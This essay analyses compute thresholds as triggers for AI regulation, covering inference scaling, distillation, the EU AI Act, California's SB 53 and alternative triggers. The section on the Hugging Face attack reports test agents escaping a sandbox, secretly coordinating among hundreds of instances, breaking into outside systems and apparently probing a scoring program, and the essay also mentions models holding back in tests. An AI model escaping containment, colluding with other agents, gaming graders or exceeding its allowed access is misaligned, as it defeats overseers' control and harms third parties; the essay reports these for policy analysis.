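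Developers can lower a model's loss with better algorithms as well as with more compute, and the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks pretraining is still the most important part of training, but his argument is mainly about loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes post-training as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. For instance, OpenAI trained models specifically for step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 could already use it productively. He accepts that such reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering the loss.

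### Letting a finished model work for longer

A developer can also improve results without changing the model. One way is to let the model reason longer before it answers, so that it can break a problem into steps and check them. Another is to run it many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

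*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. Without any retraining, it overtook the best single-attempt system at the time, which fixed 43%. It still failed on 44% of the faults, so for some of them its chance of success on each attempt must have been close to zero, and more attempts would have helped little.

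Repeated attempts at a problem help only if someone can pick out the one that worked. Software often comes with tests that do this automatically, and a hacker can see whether a break-in succeeded. When Brown and colleagues lacked such a check and chose answers by majority vote or with a second model as judge, the gains levelled off after several hundred attempts. Repeated attempts would help much less with a biology experiment that takes a week to show whether it failed.

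How much training compute can be replaced by inference compute depends on the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small model that used extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger. On maths questions that the small model could sometimes solve unaided, it could beat the larger one for the same total compute. On the hardest questions, or when the model had to answer very many questions, training the larger model was a better use of compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration not tested by experiment, that with more inference a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training could need only 10^24. In the hacking tests by Lyptus Research, increasing one model's token budget fivefold more than tripled the length of task it could complete, but no one has shown that inference can generally replace 99% of training compute.

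A safety test score is incomplete without the inference budget used to produce it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #172* that the AI researcher Noam Brown wants companies to publish benchmark results against tokens, cost or time, or at least to state the budget behind each score. Mowshowitz would go further and have safety tests give the model more compute until its results stop improving. That seems right for a hazard like hacking, since a well-funded attacker would do the same.

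In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that the consequences depend on how the extra inference compute is used. If it is used to answer users, the most capable AI will be expensive to run. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters would then also need many chips to get the best out of it. That would make published parameters somewhat less dangerous, but it would also weaken any law that regulates models based on their training compute, because the same model would be far more capable for a user who can afford more inference compute.

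Ord wrote in early 2025 that companies could instead use inference compute internally. They could let a model work on hard problems at great length, train the next model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. Capability could then rise fast out of public view, with no large pretraining run or public release to alert a regulator. By late 2026 Anthropic had several unreleased models, the latest of which scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心.

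### Small models trained by large ones

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a better model, the teacher. The teacher's answers are much richer training material than ordinary web text because they show each step of the reasoning and leave out most of the noise. The student can copy a good method instead of discovering one through long trial and error.

When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also tested how well a smaller model could learn from R1's outputs. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME, a hard maths competition for school pupils, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without using R1's outputs, and it scored only 47.0%.

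Training the student took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. Pretraining the small model on its 18 trillion tokens had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, over 4,000 times as much. Judging the student by its own training compute would miss almost everything that made it good at maths.

Companies distil their own models too. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade that model's answers. Price may explain the decision. For the same amount of output, Anthropic charged $75 for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there is little reason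 to sell an expensive model if a cheaper one can learn most of its abilities.

Distillation still requires a large training run to produce the teacher model, though the public may see only the student.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less, according to 机器之心. IT之家 reports that Kaplan gave the same figure in his article. Both men led the 2020 paper that convinced the industry of the value of scale.

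If the figure is right, frontier models in 2026 used less than a fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That would fit an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. But the two companies used different data and methods, and the comparison relies on an unaudited claim for the 2026 models and an outside estimate for Grok 4.

McCandlish also gave no totals for individual models and did not explain what he had counted, so the figure may or may not include reinforcement learning, the compute used to write synthetic data, or the training of any teacher model. The word "most" in his claim also allows for exceptions. One outside estimate, in the LessWrong discussion *my picture of the present in ai*, puts Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of their capacity, so it mainly shows how much compute Anthropic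 could have used. Mythos may be one of the exceptions, or the estimate may be far too high.

An earlier statement from Anthropic is consistent with McCandlish's. Willison records in *ethan mollick* that, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but they could have grown substantially and still be below 10^26 FLOP.

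Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because its figures support the lower legal threshold it has campaigned for since June. But a company preparing to sell shares takes a risk if it publishes a false number, and the loss figures are consistent with its other figures. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 is one of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, better algorithms and data probably caused much of that drop.

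According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research. He also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company's total compute may be as good a guide to capability as ever, even though the compute used to train one model has become a weaker one.

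### Why the biggest spenders may still get there first

Pilz and colleagues explain how efficiency gains can spread capabilities while the leading developers stay ahead. They start from how much a developer invests, so they combine algorithmic progress with cheaper hardware. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a dollar would buy about 4.2 times as much effective training each year as it did the year before.

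Improvements in training efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets. Suppose one company can spend $1 billion on training and another $10 million. If efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year, the smaller company can match the larger one's present model after about 3.2 years. By then, the larger company's budget also goes a hundred times further, so it may have developed capabilities that nobody else has. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities, like useful ones, will mostly appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute, and then spread.

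Specialised biological models could be hazardous even if their training compute never comes near the frontier. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP. The leaders can also reach a performance ceiling, where more capability no longer makes a model more useful for a task, as happened with classifiers for handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Past that point, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up.

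The model assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. In reality neither is true, which probably favours the leaders. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Companies also keep their best methods secret. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says Anthropic hid from METR's readers what is speeding up its research because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

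In early 2025, Caputo instead thought that if more pretraining stopped yielding worthwhile gains, many more companies would produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer monitor only a few firms with enormous data centres. His view and that of Pilz and colleagues lead to different predictions about models with downloadable parameters, whose developers often have less compute than the leaders. If compute matters less and less, these models should catch up with the leading ones and sometimes be the first to show a new capability. If the developers with the most compute keep their advantage, the gap should persist.

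So far, open models have remained behind the best closed models, but only by months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking and related skills. DeepSeek itself estimates that its V4 model is three to six months behind the frontier in general, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Both figures probably understate the gap, because outsiders can compare open models only with the closed models they can test, and the leading companies have better ones in-house.

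The length of the gap can't settle the question, because distillation would produce a similar gap. A developer that learns from a leader's outputs has to wait until the leader releases something, however many chips either owns. If the developers of open models use a tenth of the leaders' training compute, and algorithmic progress is three- to sixfold a year, they should be 15 to 25 months behind. A gap of 6 or 7 months would require progress of around 60-fold a year, which is Scher's figure for catch-up. The developers of open models may therefore be learning a lot from the leaders' models, or they may be using much more than a tenth of the compute.

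Cases where distillation is impossible would provide better evidence. If a leading company kept a new model entirely to itself for a year and open models still matched it, access to its outputs could not explain why. It would also help to know which developer first reached each new capability, how much compute that developer had in total, and how much went into the model, including reinforcement learning and any teacher model. If the companies with the most chips were usually first, even when the model that reached the capability was small, Pilz and colleagues would be right about who develops new capabilities first, but a threshold based on a single training run could still miss the model.

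## Where laws draw the line by training compute, and what the line catches and misses

A legislature that wants strict rules only for dangerous models needs a way to identify them before they cause harm. Since 2023, several legislatures have chosen training compute as the measure.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler give the main arguments for drawing the line by training compute. Compute rises roughly with what a model can do, and so with the harm it could cause. Developers can calculate it before training starts, so their duties can begin before the model exists. Outsiders can check it to some extent, because data centre owners know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies.

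Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. These estimates cover only the final training run and exclude staff and failed experiments.

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, rather than as a precise measure of risk. The regulator then uses the results of the examination to decide what the developer has to do. Clinics use age in this way when they invite everyone over 50 to a cancer screening. Most of the people they invite are healthy, and the cutoff misses some younger people who are ill, but clinics don't start treatment based on age alone.

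In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep overtaking larger ones, partly because of better data and post-training. She also found no good scientific justification for the specific thresholds governments had picked. If governments still use compute, she recommends a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes, such as one covering a fixed top percentage of the models released each year, alongside other measures of risk.

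Her evidence counts heavily against using a fixed compute threshold as the only test, but less against using it as a first filter. A filter can make many mistakes and still be useful if a second step corrects them, so much depends on whether a law has that step.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California had a similar objection to SB 1047, a strict bill he vetoed in September 2024. His main problem was that it covered all large models whatever their risk, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). The experts he then appointed wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They considered compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought it worked best combined with others, such as risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" (how widely people use it).

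### The thresholds in law

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test | What passing the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
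| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | For all: a transparency report on each new model, and incident reports. For large developers: also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
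| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10^26, plus conditions on the technology and its risk | None for these duties | Risk assessment throughout the system's life, and a process for handling safety incidents |

President Trump revoked the US order, but state law still uses its figure of 10^26. Illinois has passed SB 315, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it and New York's law as similar frameworks inspired by California's.

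The revenue test separates companies that can afford a compliance department from those that can't. Under SB 53, a start-up with no sales that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have only the lighter duties, although it had spent about $280 million on chips. A company with $10 billion in sales whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the law, even if that model were better than the start-up's.

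SB 53 is mild even for the companies it fully covers. A California State Assembly analysis calls its approach "very light-touch" and says the bill relies on transparency to ensure safety. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the estimated cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### How the EU presumption works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification to the Commission, but it must show that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks.

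This should become easier over time for a model just above the threshold. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023, but a new model that performed no better would be far behind the best ones today, and its provider could submit benchmark scores to show this. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators didn't expect many such requests, and the Commission may not welcome dozens.

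The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- what the model takes in and produces, with biological sequences as one example;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy, and the tools it can use;
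- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The EU has the second step that Heim and Koessler recommend, because a developer can contest the classification of a model above the compute threshold and officials can designate a model below it. California's SB 53 allows neither. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

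Designation has limits too, because someone first has to notice the model and collect evidence about it, usually after the model is already in use. By then, its developer may have published the parameters.

The total also depends on what the developer must count. The AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines leave out work that only measures the model, such as safety tests, and allow estimates with a 30% margin of error. SB 53 includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

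Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can make little difference to a model's total. DeepSeek fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 800,000 answers written by R1. Generating them took only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/10,000 of the Qwen model's pretraining compute. Training R1 took far more compute, but neither law clearly adds a teacher's training compute to its student's total. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

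### Capable models below the line

A threshold produces a false negative when a model that deserves scrutiny falls below it, as DeepSeek-R1 does. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added comparatively little compute. R1 scores 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 129 for Llama 3.1 405B, yet the EU presumes systemic risk for those two models and not for R1.

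The 10^26 threshold may now miss many of the world's best models. If McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for most of them. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer, and need a safety framework, if it had trained or started to train a single model above the threshold. But the framework has to cover only models above the threshold, so for the rest the public would depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

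Even much smaller models can be dangerous when misused. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration in June by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. Because the model runs on the infected machines, nobody can cut it off the way a company can cut off an attacker who uses a chatbot it monitors. Matias and Zhang conclude that open models and agents also urgently need independent incident reporting.

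If Pilz and colleagues are right that the biggest spenders usually reach dangerous capabilities first, a threshold that catches their models at least gives regulators time to prepare for cheaper ones. It doesn't provide that time if the first model to reach the capability is below the threshold, and the time doesn't help much if nobody uses it to prepare.

Biology provides the strongest case for a lower threshold. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that is only 58% identical to the closest known one. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi and colleagues argue that the European Commission should designate it as such anyway.

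Annex XIII supports them by naming biological sequences, which suggests legislators had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines, such a model should be able to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does neither, although its training compute exceeds the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Supporters of designating ESM3 can reply that the threshold is only indicative and that the model performs many distinct tasks, from predicting a protein's shape to designing a new one. But by the same reasoning, a weather model could count as general-purpose, because forecasting rain and tracking hurricanes are also distinct tasks.

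The case for examining ESM3 therefore seems stronger than the case that this law covers it. The revoked US order handled the problem more simply, with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, which ESM3 exceeds tenfold. But that threshold does not account for what a developer left out of the data. Evo 2 exceeds it by even more, although its training DNA excluded viruses that infect people. AlphaFold, at about 10^20 FLOP, is far below it.

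### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known failure of California's law had a different cause. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced internal prototype. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems, and deliberately left its usual safeguards off. According to Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the agents escaped, combined several exploits to break into Hugging Face, and went undetected for days. They also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

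METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

OpenAI had no duty to report any of this to California. State officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, explains. The law requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

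- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

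A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did neither, so it fell outside the first three categories.

The fourth category is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reports that this exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. To bring the attack under this category, the state would have had to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which it evidently didn't believe.

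OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the prototype, so one or both may have been below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. But even if both were far above it, the incident would not have been reportable, because the harm was too small.

The state's proposed remedy suggests the same cause. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, recommends a wider definition of a reportable incident. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. Neither his account nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a lower compute threshold.

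If SB 53 were widened to count a loss of control that injures no one, the compute threshold could become the next gap, because the law would still cover only frontier models. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. If any of these models was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, its incident would still not be reportable under the wider definition.

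OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report. Outside investigators could examine this case only because OpenAI gave them access.

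OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. California's legislators return on 7 December, but Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of both houses vote for it as an urgent measure or the governor calls a special session.

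### How many models will cross the line

Fixed thresholds also catch models that are not at the frontier, and they catch more of them as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). Most of the models above 10^25 FLOP will then be well behind the frontier, but the EU will presume that all of them are among the most advanced.

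The forecast assumes that developers keep scaling up their largest training runs. If Anthropic's claim is true and holds for other companies, fewer models may pass 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected. They also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

A moving threshold of this kind keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it makes the law harder to plan for, because a developer's duties would depend on how much compute its competitors had used, which most of them keep secret. If Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP were the largest training run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it could still miss a frontier model trained with less compute.

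By late 2026, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP had become a political dispute. Anthropic wants federal law to set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rules would cover developers of less capable systems, and that well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

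The 100-fold gap may be much too large. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, and a threshold of 10^27 would miss nearly all of them. Sacks may still be right about some companies' largest models, since Grok 4 probably took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, so its effect on small firms depends on how the law defines "large". With a revenue test like California's, a start-up with $50 million in sales would be exempt however much compute it used. His point about small firms would be strong if compute were the only test, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the rent assumed earlier. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price is falling.

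Large companies with ordinary models are the most likely to face unnecessary duties. A supermarket chain with billions in sales could train a mediocre model for customer service and cross both thresholds. An exemption for models well behind the frontier, similar to the EU's rebuttal, would deal with this.

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, meaning that it wanted regulation for its own benefit. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit everyone. Anthropic does have an interest in how its rivals are regulated, but a threshold of 10^25 would probably bring more of its own models under the law, which makes the accusation less plausible.

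### Other ways to decide who is covered

Each alternative to training compute becomes known at a different time, and companies can avoid each in a different way.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | How a company could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Train on another model's outputs, or leave some steps out of the total | Efficient and specialised models, and gains from inference |
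| Tested capability | During or after training | Test with too little inference compute or poor tools | Hazards nobody tests for, and models that hold back in tests |
| Number of users | After release | Publish the parameters, so that nobody can count users | Internal models, and rare but very harmful uses |
| Revenue or research spending | Usually once a year | Move the work to a separate company | Start-ups without sales, and cheap copies |
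| Whole company, by total compute or spending | Before any particular model exists | Split the company, or relabel the spending | Small developers, and people who modify open models |

Tested capability is the most direct trigger for regulation, because a law about hacking should presumably apply to models that can hack. OpenAI's own policy already works this way, which is how GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical. Some of the proposals that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made on 30 November would put a similar approach into law. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test the most advanced models, and wants the authorities to be able to block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

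Testing costs money, though, and somebody has to decide which models to test. If the law covers only models that fail a dangerous-capability test, a developer that doesn't test its model has nothing to report. Capability therefore works better as a second criterion. A law can use compute or company size to set who must run the tests, then use the results to set what else those developers must do.

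The number of users is a better guide to ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, than to catastrophic ones, because one user is enough if the model helps with a biological weapon. Users are also counted only after release, which is too late for harm that happens earlier, as it did at Hugging Face.

Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities. But revenue alone has little to do with danger, so California's SB 53 uses it only to decide which developers above the compute threshold have heavier duties. The law includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid those duties by placing its model in a subsidiary. A threshold based on research spending would catch a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing, which a revenue threshold would miss.

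The broadest alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it secures its systems and uses models internally, and that a trigger based on the company, such as its research spending, won't go out of date with each new training method. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

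A company-wide rule would have suited the Hugging Face incident well, because the duty to contain agents would have applied to every experiment at OpenAI, and nobody would have had to establish how much compute a prototype had used. Such a rule is also consistent with Kaplan's claim that total compute still matters even though single training runs matter less. A developer could no longer stay below the compute threshold by spreading its compute over teacher models, synthetic data and several smaller runs.

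The 2025 California report was sceptical of triggers based on a developer's general characteristics, such as its number of employees. Staff numbers don't show whether a company trains dangerous models, which even a small team can do. Total AI compute is a better measure, but a regulator would need companies to report it. The November 2026 recommendations would provide some of that information. Wiblin explains that companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research, and that the state could cap that share. He warns that the law has to define AI research so that companies can't get around the definition by relabelling their work.

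The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot measure that went further. The measure would create a state commission to oversee companies that develop or control advanced AI and meet other criteria. These companies would have to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. The notification requirement would be difficult to apply, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

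Anthropic's draft federal bill from October uses expected harm to decide when a model can be suspended, rather than who has duties. A federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Independent evaluators who found such a threat would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. They could find one only in models they had examined, so a law with this trigger also needs a rule for which models to evaluate.
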